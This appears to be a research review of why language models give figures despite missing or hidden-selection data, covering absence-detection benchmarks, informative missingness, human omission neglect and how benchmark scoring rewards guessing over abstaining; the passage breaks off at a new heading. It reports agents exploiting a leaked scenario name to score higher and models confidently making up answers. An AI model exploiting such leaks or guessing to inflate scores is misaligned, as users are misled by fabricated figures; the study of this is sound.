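Other models graded each agent's explanation against the true mechanism. Between 87% and 92% of sessions scored zero on each of the three criteria for causal reasoning. None of the six grading criteria specifically covers whether the agent noticed the missing drones, and the game requires a final design, so an agent cannot decline. CausalGame therefore measures how much hidden selection harms a model's decisions, but not whether the model would abstain.

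### An accidental hint

A fault in the game's software showed some agents the scenario's internal name, such as "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift", in one data field. One agent worked out from the name alone that conditions would change before the final flight. Across 13 affected models, agents repeated the name in 20% to 62% of their final reports. Survival in those trials averaged 18.5 points higher than under the corrected software, which produced the main results.

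This suggests that models can act on a visible clue about how a scenario works. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because the comparison selects trials in which the agent repeated the name, and those agents may have relied on it more than others did. The name also reveals more than the selection, since the word "trap" signals that the obvious answer is wrong. Even the corrected game may contain this hint, because the prompt templates in the appendix are headed "Antenna Trap Experiment".

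### The 2024 survivorship test

An older test does not use the aircraft. Malberg and colleagues evaluated 20 models for 30 cognitive biases by giving them a series of management decisions. In the survivorship test, the model has to pick good candidates from a pool of good and bad ones, and is told how common some characteristic is. It then rates, from 1 to 7, how important that characteristic is for telling the two groups apart.

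Each test has two versions. The control prompt gives the percentages of good and bad candidates with the characteristic, for example 93% and 92%. The treatment prompt gives only the percentage for good candidates. The computer draws both percentages from the range 90% to 95%, so the control prompt always shows that the characteristic is almost useless for telling good candidates from bad ones.

The bias score compares the two ratings:

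score = (rating without the comparison − rating with it) ÷ the larger of the two ratings

A model that rates the characteristic as 2 in the control version and 6 in the treatment version scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Equal ratings give a score of zero. The average score across the 20 models was 0.41, among the highest of the 30 biases.

Stronger models often had higher scores. GPT-4o scored 0.79 and GPT-3.5 Turbo −0.01. Within Meta's Llama family, the score was 0.82 for the 405-billion-parameter model, 0.39 for the 8-billion and 0.12 for the 1-billion. The small models' lower scores need not mean that they were better at noticing the missing figure, since a model that gives the same rating whatever it reads scores zero. A high score requires a low rating in the control version, so the larger models probably understood the comparison when they had it but did not allow for its absence.

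A cautious model can also get a high score, because the test has no option for "not enough information". A model that correctly answers 1 in the control version, then picks the middle of the scale because it cannot tell, moves from 1 to 4 and scores 0.75, which is close to GPT-4o's result. It is also reasonable to consider a characteristic more useful when the figure for bad candidates is unknown than when it is known to be almost the same.

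The missing percentage is easier to infer than the lost drones. Even a reader who doesn't know how the data were produced can see from the question that telling good from bad requires figures for both. The business settings also make it less likely that a model will answer by recalling Wald's story. All the models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Survivorship bias has received little attention even in fields where it is a familiar problem. In finance, for example, a dataset of currently listed companies leaves out those that went bankrupt. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that only two (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias.

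### Statistical traps with the evidence in the table

Selection can also create a relationship between things that are unrelated. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 10% have disease A and 10% have disease B, independently of each other. Ten people then have both, 90 have only A and 90 have only B. The local hospital admits everyone who has either disease and nobody else. Only 10% of its 100 patients with A also have B, while all 90 patients without A have B, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. A researcher with only the hospital's records would conclude that A protects people against B.

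This is Berkson's paradox. Statisticians call hospital admission a collider because it has two causes. The false relationship appears when someone looks only at cases with one value of the collider. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) presents a benchmark called CausalPitfalls that includes five datasets with this structure, each with three binary variables, including the collider. The benchmark grades models on whether they recognise the paradox and correct for it.

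The same benchmark tests models on Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses or disappears when the data are split into subgroups. For example, treatment A might cure 9 of 10 mild cases and 30 of 90 severe ones, while treatment B cures 72 of 90 mild cases and 2 of 10 severe ones. A does better in both groups, but its overall cure rate is 39%, compared with 74% for B, because most of its patients had severe cases.

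Whether such a trap is a hidden gap depends on which columns the analyst gets. If the table includes severity, a model can find the reversal by splitting the data on that column. Otherwise no calculation will reveal it, and the model needs information about how doctors chose the treatment. In the Berkson datasets the collider is one of the variables, so a model can at least consider its role. The hospital's own file would contain only the 190 admitted patients, with nothing to show that the other 810 people were missing.

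A model may also pass these tests by recognizing the paradox. Statistics courses commonly teach both paradoxes, usually with the same few examples. Newly generated numbers stop a model from repeating a remembered answer, but a familiar setup with two diseases and a hospital can still prompt it to name the paradox. Success on such a dataset is therefore weaker evidence that a model would check how an unfamiliar dataset was produced.

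### When a test that nobody ordered carries information

In a hospital, a missing measurement can be a clue. Doctors order some blood tests only when they suspect something serious, so a patient without a result may have looked stable. This is called informative missingness. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, examined whether language models use that clue. They took the records of 500 emergency patients in a coronary care unit and asked models to estimate each patient's risk of dying there from the first 48 hours of data.

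The models saw the same patients under four conditions:

- The record left out any test that nobody had performed.
- The record listed those tests as "Not measured".
- An instruction also asked the model to analyse why features were missing and whether their absence was informative.
- An instruction told the model that a missing value reflected a clinician's judgement that the patient was stable, and that it should treat the absence as a protective sign.

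The main measure was log-loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. These are the results for four sizes of the Qwen3 model, given no example patients.

| Model size (parameters) | Left out | "Not measured" | Asked why | Told why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
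| 14 billion | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Marking the missing tests made almost no difference on average. It changed the predictions for individual patients, but worsened them about as often as it improved them. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) improved from 0.58 to 0.52 when it received the marks, so they contained useful information, but the language models did not use that information without help.

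Asking the models to work out the reason helped the two smaller ones and made the two larger ones worse. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger models tended to raise their risk estimates when given this instruction. These models seem to have treated a missing test as a bad sign. Only the explicit explanation lowered the log-loss for models of every size.

Calibration followed a similar pattern. The researchers grouped predictions by estimated risk and measured how far each group's average estimate was from its actual death rate. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average gap was 26 percentage points whether or not the record marked the missing tests, 28 points when the model had to work out why they were missing, and 18 when the prompt gave the reason.

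Part of the improvement could have a simpler cause. If a model overestimates risk in general, any instruction to treat something as protective will bring its estimates closer to the truth. There is some evidence that the effect was more specific, since the patients whose predictions improved tended to be the ones for whom the marks had helped the logistic regression.

The smallest model seems to have learned from the marks on missing tests once it was given example patients with known outcomes. After 50 examples, its log-loss was 0.60 with the missing tests marked and 0.84 with them left out. For the other three sizes, the difference was at most 0.06. But the 14-billion-parameter model with the explicit explanation did worse with 50 examples (0.52) than with none (0.43), and the researchers found that examples could make models overconfident about patients who looked severely ill but survived.

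Of the studies with hidden selection, this one comes closest to comparing visible and invisible gaps, because it keeps the patients the same and changes only how the missing tests appear. A visible mark helped little until the prompt explained the process behind it, which complicates the idea that visibility is what matters. But every model had to give a probability, so the study cannot show whether a mark makes abstention more likely. It also cannot show how the strongest models would behave, since the largest in the table has 32 billion parameters.

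None of these studies both matches visible and invisible gaps item by item and lets the model decline to answer. Files (c) and (d) of the customer survey would make such a pair, because any difference in how often a model abstains would be due to the note. A third version could state that 600 customers never replied, to separate the effect of knowing that a gap exists from that of knowing its size.

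## The view that an absence gives a model nothing to notice

A model may react to 600 blank cells but not to 600 deleted rows. The simplest explanation is that only the blanks are in its input. Each blank cell in file (b) of the customer survey takes up a place in the text the model processes, while file (d) has nothing in it for the same customers. If that is right, incentives and effort have little to do with the difference, and the remedy is to mark the gap in the input.

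The best argument for this view comes from how language models process text.

### Queries, keys and weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 whose central operation is attention. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Attention then combines information from different positions in four steps:

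1. From each token's numbers, the model computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that is relevant at that position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value is the information itself.
2. The model multiplies the query at one position, number by number, with the key at each position it can draw on, and adds up the products. The total is a score, which is high when query and key match.
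3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, which go on to the next stage of processing.

For a query q and keys k that are each d numbers long, the third step is:

weight on position i = exp(q · kᵢ ÷ √d) ÷ sum over all positions j of exp(q · kⱼ ÷ √d)

Suppose a column holds "yes", "yes", "no" and a blank, and a query matches blanks. If the scaled score is 3 for the blank and 0 for the other cells, the blank gets a weight of 20.1 ÷ 23.1, or 87%, and the others get about 4% each. If someone deletes the fourth row, the deleted text has no key for the query to match, so the remaining cells get a third each. The weights still add up to one, and none of them represents the lost row.

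A model could still infer that data might be missing. Its parameters also contain general knowledge, such as the fact that few surveys get a reply from everyone, and a column header like "satisfaction rating" could trigger the use of that knowledge. But the trigger has to be something in the input, so it can't be a deleted row.

### Finding deleted lines with the original at hand

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) proposed the attention account after testing 14 models on a task that a short program could solve. Each model received a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and had to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 test cases used poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software). For the poems, the prompt described the copy as a student's recitation from memory.

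The score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed lines that really are missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that listed every line of a poem would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, and would score about 18%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, averaged 69.6%, scoring 96.0% on numbers, 72.7% on poems and 40.0% on pull requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged slightly more, at 71.2%. Mixtral 8x7B averaged 14.7%, although it had a perfect score at finding a stray piece of information in a text of the same length. All these models are now old, and the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 in June 2026. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current models, which can often write a program to compare two files.

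To check that deletions were the difficulty, Fu and colleagues had three of the models find inserted lines instead. The models scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests, and did 56.9% worse on average when they had to find deletions. However, the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or in code even to a reader without the original. Inserting lines of verse into the poems would have been a fairer comparison.

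The more direct test was to mark each deletion with a placeholder, either ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Model | No placeholder | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |

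Fu and colleagues report an average improvement of 35.7%, which matches the table. This is a relative gain averaged over both placeholders; the average gain in percentage points is about 16. The "missing line" placeholder alone gives a relative gain of 41.9%, or 18 points.

The attention account predicts these gains, since a placeholder has a key. But a placeholder also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help a human reader too. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 52% even with every deletion marked, so noticing the gaps was not its only difficulty. It also had to find the right lines in the original and copy them exactly.

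The original is part of the input in this task, so the deleted line has a key there, but its absence from the copy has no key. A model has to detect the absence indirectly, by searching the copy for a match to each line of the original. When a line has no match, the attention weights spread over poor candidates instead of concentrating on one good one, and a model could in principle learn to use that difference.

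### Clinical notes with a fact removed

Fu and colleagues tested only deletions of exact text, with the original alongside. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in medical records. Some doctors use AI "scribes" that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. A second model, the judge, can compare the note with the transcript and flag errors. In three published audits of scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

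Fox and colleagues needed notes they knew were complete. Notes written by clinicians were unsuitable because all 98 that the team checked differed from their transcripts in at least one material respect. The team therefore had models extract a list of facts from each transcript, and used the list to repair the note. They then planted an omission by removing one fact from the repaired note, such as a drug allergy, or a false statement by adding or altering one. A panel of models checked that each removed fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the text no longer read well. The evaluation set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes.

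Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model. The designs varied in whether the judge had to check completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, where guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on false statements and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When the researchers ran two of the designs on a Gemini-family model, the gap was just as wide.

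In practice, a judge has one note and no clean version to compare it with. In that setting, the design with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than chance. Some designs flagged more than 40% of the omissions, but also about 32% of the clean notes. The nearest equivalent test for false statements used a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. The design with the best paired score caught 51.3% of those errors with 10% false alarms, although it had no transcript to check against.

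Most of the obvious remedies helped little or not at all. The paired score on omissions rose by about 0.05 or less on average when models were asked about completeness, gave scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, or judged each note eight times. Explicitly telling them to report omissions had about the same effect. An automatic search for better prompts produced no gain that held up on new notes.

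Placeholders don't help here either. As Fox and colleagues point out, a judge that knew where to put one would already have found the omission. In the customer survey, anyone able to insert 600 blank rows into file (d) must likewise already know that 600 customers did not reply.

### Turning an absence into a list of checks

Changing the task did work. A model first listed the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked whether the note contained each one. This replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with about 39 narrow ones, such as whether the note recorded an allergy to clindamycin. On 131 omissions that Fox and colleagues had set aside, this method raised the paired score to 0.79, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best of the eight designs.

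Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having the list, and the rest to giving a separate verdict on each fact. When an ordinary judge received a similar list but still gave one overall score, its paired score rose only from 0.57 to 0.63.

They turned this into two working detectors:

- The first flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. It caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of the clean notes.
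- The second carried out the whole procedure in a single prompt, with more room for reasoning. It caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

Even the better detector missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. When the note still stated the removed fact elsewhere, the first detector caught none and the second caught 4 of 57, though it is debatable whether such a note has omitted the fact at all.

The method could have an unfair advantage, because Fox and colleagues also built the test by listing facts from transcripts. But a cruder version with different prompts, which listed about 62 facts for each consultation, did equally well. That version is also the best evidence against a purely architectural explanation. Its coverage score, the share of listed facts that it found in the note, separated flawed notes from clean ones at 0.82 for omissions and only 0.67 for false statements. The same underlying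 model had barely detected omissions before, but now it detected them better than false statements.

The weakness therefore depends on whether the judge works through the note or the transcript. A judge that checks each statement in the note against the transcript will never reach a fact that the note leaves out, but it would reach that fact if it went through the transcript instead.

Because file (d) has no transcript, a model would have to build its checklist from what it knows about surveys: how many customers the firm invited, how many replied, and whether anyone removed rows. It could look for each of these in the file and its documentation, and would find none. Fox and colleagues tested only cases where a full record existed, so their results do not show whether models can write such a checklist on their own.

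*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which tested models as reviewers of lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms, gives some reason for doubt. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters detected faulty entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. They readily suggested additions, about 1.1 for each list that was already complete, but when two entries were missing, they recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time. A frontier model detected faulty entries only 1.4 to 1.5 times as often as missing ones. The paper attributes this improvement to a greater willingness to add entries, not to a better ability to find the missing ones.

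### People overlook missing information too

Psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for insensitivity to missing information. In a 1992 study, people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras judged a camera just as favourably and confidently when they were told a few good features as when they were told many. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) investigated why in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*. They gave 171 students comments on one of two sets of four bicycle features, then asked which features matter most in judging bicycles in general. On average, students named 2.25 of the features they had read about and 1.23 of those in the other set, so what they read had influenced their idea of what a description should contain.

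The 18 students who knew a lot about bicycles showed no significant difference, but the group is too small to support a firm conclusion. An expert presumably has a list of relevant features in mind before reading the description.

In another of their experiments, 98 business students read about three good features of a car and divided 100% of importance among the features on a list. One group's list had nine features, and the other's had only the three in the description. Both lists ended with "all other attributes". The three described features should have received the same total weight either way, but they got 34.7% on the full list and 80.8% on the short one. Students with the full list also rated the car lower, at an average of 0.31 compared with 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4. (The paper prints these two averages in reverse order, but its text makes clear which group's was lower.) The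 fuller list made people more cautious, much as a checklist made the AI judges better at finding omissions.

These students did not know what the descriptions left out or why. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment on selection neglect, the failure to allow for how a sample came about, in which participants knew the selection rules. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate came to the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could start.

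In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw 150 first and guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

The average of the four visible numbers is 130. The 74 participants in this condition estimated 119 on average. A control group of 38, who also saw a 70 for each hidden number, estimated 110 on average. The difference between the two groups resembles the difference between file (d) and a file that lists the missing customers, except that Enke's participants knew exactly how the selection worked.

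The mean of 119 combines two kinds of participant. Across this condition and two variants of it, about half of the participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those either corrected for the hidden numbers exactly or ignored them completely.

Enke then tested whether people forgot the hidden numbers or remembered them but could not make the correction. Three results point to forgetting:

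- Neglect was as common when the computer hid numbers at random, which left no selection to correct for.
- It increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though every hidden number was a 70.
- It fell when the screen carried a hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown. On a scale where 0 is a full correction and 1 is complete neglect, the mean fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

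The hint did not eliminate neglect, so some people probably had trouble with the correction as well.

### Attention is only part of the explanation

People overlook missing information too, and they have no queries or keys, so a transformer's architecture cannot be the general reason for the error, though it could still be the reason in models. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that transformers lack the limited capacity that makes people miss things in plain sight, so similar behaviour in models must have a different cause. People and models also differ in at least one respect. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. However, the task was different, and the physicians may have had a mental checklist, as the bicycle experts probably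 did.

A broader version of the view, which fits both people and models, is that a reader who starts from the material at hand will not consider what is missing unless something prompts them to. A placeholder, a hint or a checklist can do this, and each improved results in at least one of the experiments. If this is right, the note in file (c) of the customer survey should make a model abstain more often than file (d) does, and asking how many customers were invited should narrow the difference.

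Neither version explains why models answer despite gaps that are easy to find. A question about satisfaction names the column it needs, and a model can compare that name with a short list of headers. The deleted column has no key, but failing to find it is evidence that it is missing. In TrustDABench, Gemini 3 Pro searched for a "Total Score" column, found none, and created one. In the hospital study, marking tests as "Not measured" gave the models something to notice but barely improved their predictions.

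People also fill gaps that they have noticed. *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026) describes how consumers who detect an omission often infer the missing facts and become more confident as a result. There is evidence that models, too, can often identify a gap when asked about it directly. If a model has found the gap and still gives a figure, the cause must lie in what happens after detection.

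## The view that scoring rewards an answer over a blank

A model that has found a gap may still give a figure because the tests that shaped its development gave no points for stopping. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this argument about factual questions. They start from the most common way of marking a test: 1 point for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's confidence in its answer is c, its expected scores are:

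answering: c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c

abstaining: 0

A guess therefore never scores less than a blank, and on average it scores more if it has any chance of being right. A model that always guesses will outscore one that knows the same things but admits uncertainty.

Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and which models to release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a lower grade than a fair answer that contains false statements.

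*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row below shows right answers minus wrong answers.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
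| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, although it made more than three times as many errors. With instructions never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison therefore came from abstaining more, not from having less knowledge.

Human ratings may add to the pressure to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that many models learn from people's preferences between replies, and people often prefer a confident reply to a hedged one.

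Applying the argument to data gaps assumes that some answer could be marked right. If the satisfaction column is missing from the customer survey, there may be no right answer, and a guess then scores no better than a blank. A model developed on tests where nearly every question has an answer could still plausibly come to answer every question, but this does not follow from the scoring arithmetic.

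### How a penalty changes the arithmetic

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero when c × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − c) × t, which simplifies to c > t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Giving t points for a blank and none for a wrong answer has the same effect, because answering then earns c on average and abstaining earns t.

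Some exams already score a wrong answer below a blank. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. Suppose an exam offers five options per question, gives one point for a correct choice and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. A blind guess is right one time in five, so it earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points on average. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of being right and should guess.

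Students usually know the marking rule before they start a test. But most earlier tests of language models that penalised errors did not state the penalty in the question, so a model could not adjust to it.

### Confidence at a gap that leaves no mark

Suppose a model calculates that 80% of customers are satisfied, and this estimate has a 30% chance of being close enough to the truth to count as right. The threshold is 75%, so a wrong answer loses 3 points. File (b) has 600 blanks, and the model correctly puts its chance of being right at 30%. File (d) has 400 complete rows, and the model puts its chance at 90%.

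| | File (b), visible gap | File (d), invisible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 30% | 90% |
| Expected score for answering | 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 | 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = +0.6 |
| What the model does | Abstains | Answers |
| True chance of being right | 30% | 30% |
| Average score it really earns | 0 | −1.8 |

A penalty stated in the prompt can therefore make the model abstain only when it already doubts its answer. A larger penalty does not solve the problem, because anything above 9 points would make the model abstain on file (d) but also on every complete file where its 90% confidence was justified.

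When wrong answers are not penalized, the scoring view predicts that a model will answer at both visible and invisible gaps, which fits the low refusal rates in TrustDABench. It predicts more abstention at visible gaps only if errors are penalized and the model is more uncertain when a gap is visible. The scoring view does not explain that difference in uncertainty, so another account is needed, such as the view that an absence gives a model nothing to notice.

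### What training with a penalty could teach

A model can be 90% confident about file (d) without being overconfident in general. Suppose 100 files all look complete, but ten have lost rows through selection. The model answers correctly on 87 of the 90 complete files and on three of the other ten. It is right on 90 of the 100, so 90% confidence is accurate on average.

The table compares this model with one that detects the ten selected files and abstains on them, but otherwise gives the same answers.

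| Marking | Answers all 100 | Abstains on the ten |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, true answers | 90 | 87 |
| Penalty of 3, true answers | 90 − 30 = 60 | 87 − 9 = 78 |
| Penalty of 3, answer key computed from the same files | 97 − 9 = 88 | 87 − 9 = 78 |

Detecting the selection and abstaining lowers the score by three points when errors carry no penalty but raises it by 18 when they do, so training with penalties could in principle teach a model to look for signs of selection. That lesson might not carry over to new kinds of gap. Another risk is that the model learns to abstain on everything, which *KARL* (2026) reports often happened with fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.

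In the last row, the answer key has the same flaw as the data. The key for each selected file is calculated from its surviving rows, so all ten flawed answers count as right. Abstaining now scores ten points less than answering, and the penalty for errors does not prevent this.

### Where a flawed answer key can come from

Answer keys of this kind are easy to produce by accident. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests and trains data-analysis agents and generates its own training examples. An agent receives a dataset and a sample question, invents new questions, and solves each one by running code on the dataset. Its result becomes the reference answer. Other runs then attempt the same question, and a model judges each attempt on six criteria, including whether the question is clear and solvable and whether the answer fits the code's output. Nie and colleagues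 started with 3,700 questions and kept 2,000 pairs of a question and a worked solution.

None of the six criteria covers how the data were collected. If file (d) went through this process with the question "What share of customers is satisfied?", the reference answer would almost certainly be 80%. The judge could reject the question as unsolvable, but only if it identified a possible gap without being prompted to look for one. Nie and colleagues used the examples for imitation rather than scoring, but a model that imitates such an answer learns the same mistake.

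When a gap is invisible, a grader needs information from outside the file to correct the answer key. Firms A and B produce identical files, but the reply "80%" is right for firm A and wrong for firm B. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out errors that depend on context beyond the question and the reply. A test designer can get the correct answer by calculating it from a complete dataset before removing any rows.

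### Points for answers without the data

Benchmarks can also reward answers even when the data is obviously missing. Nie and colleagues withheld the data files from agents on three benchmarks whose questions are supposed to require them. On average, accuracy fell by 40.5% on QRData, which tests statistical and causal reasoning, by 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, and by 86.8% on DAEval. Most of the score on DAEval therefore does depend on the files.

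They attribute the remaining correct answers to memorised material, general knowledge and patterns in the questions. Some QRData questions are also multiple choice, so a guess has a reasonable chance of being right. To remove questions that can be answered without the files from their own collection, Nie and colleagues had five leading models attempt each question without them and dropped any that at least three got right. Applying the same filter to QRData lowered the accuracy of every model they compared, by up to about 21% in relative terms.

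Suppose an agent without the file has a 35% chance of being right. Under ordinary marking, answering scores 0.35 points on average and declining scores zero. With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, answering would score 0.35 − 3 × 0.65 = −1.6 on average. The experiment shows that accuracy on benchmarks like these can include points for answers that did not use the data, and that it is practical to filter out the questions that allow this. It does not show that taking these benchmarks taught any model to answer without data, because they normally supply the files.

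### Responses to a stated penalty

If models act on a stated penalty for wrong answers, adding one to the prompt should make them abstain more when in doubt. Kalai and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper, using SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. With 1 point deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 without the scoring rule in the prompt and 0.18 with it. The other three also improved. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

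The same experiment shows why a developer who looks only at accuracy might reject a method that reduces errors. The method has a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, it cut accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary marking, but raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30 under a stated penalty of 1.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports a less encouraging test of the proposal. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the average rate fell from 24% to 19%. Telling the models they could reply "I abstain" had a far larger effect than changing the threshold.

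One explanation would be that small models cannot judge their own confidence, so Moon supplied it. Each model saw its own answer, the marking rule, and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%". It then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, a model that follows the rule would answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. The average score was 0.04 on a measure where 1 is a perfect response to the threshold and 0 is no response.

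Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31 in this exercise. Even so, when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three percentage points. These models are much weaker than the four in the SimpleQA experiment, which did respond in the right direction. Moon also cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, so a model can also abstain too often.

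Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. A program asked the model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and released the answer only if the probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this scored better than letting the models decide whether to answer, even when the prompt had named "I abstain" as a reply. But at a threshold of 75%, a program calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another scored worse than always abstaining. A program calibrated on complete data files could fail in the same way on files with hidden selection, though the experiment did not test data files.

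### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, agrees that marking without penalties encourages models to attempt every question. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of difficult factual questions, and wrong answers lose points in the main score. But the firm does not want penalties everywhere, because it considers failed attempts useful in work such as writing new software. It thinks a model should never make up facts, though. A data-analysis agent does both kinds of work, since it writes scripts that can crash with little harm and reports figures that are made-up facts if they are wrong.

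The test also yields what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

The firm published the October 2026 rates below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and the November rate in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. For Gemini 4 Argon, the setting comes from the Artificial Analysis results page, where it has the lowest rate.

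| Model | Effort setting | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

The rate does not measure how often a model is wrong overall. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses on six of the other ten has a rate of 60% but makes six errors. One that gets 20 right and guesses on eight of the other 80 has a rate of 10% but makes eight errors. Effort settings also differ between companies, so the table is not a strict comparison.

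Even so, the differences are too large for a simple version of the scoring view to explain. These companies all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet one model guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly and another on one in 25. Rates can also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 51% of such questions, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Developers therefore seem able to reduce guessing a great deal while accuracy remains the usual headline measure, though these figures do not show how.

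AA-Omniscience measures doubt about facts that a model has to recall, and none of its questions depends on how a dataset was produced. A model with a rate of 4% clearly can decline when it is unsure, but it could still read file (d), find no reason to decline, and answer 80%.

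## The view that respondents settle for a passable answer

Long before language models existed, survey researchers were collecting answers from people who had no basis for them. Some researchers think that a good answer takes effort, so respondents who do not much care settle for a passable one. Others emphasize the social setting, in which an interviewer has asked a question and plainly expects a reply. On either account, a model that reports 80% for the customer survey resembles a person who found a usable figure and stopped there.

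### Answers without opinions

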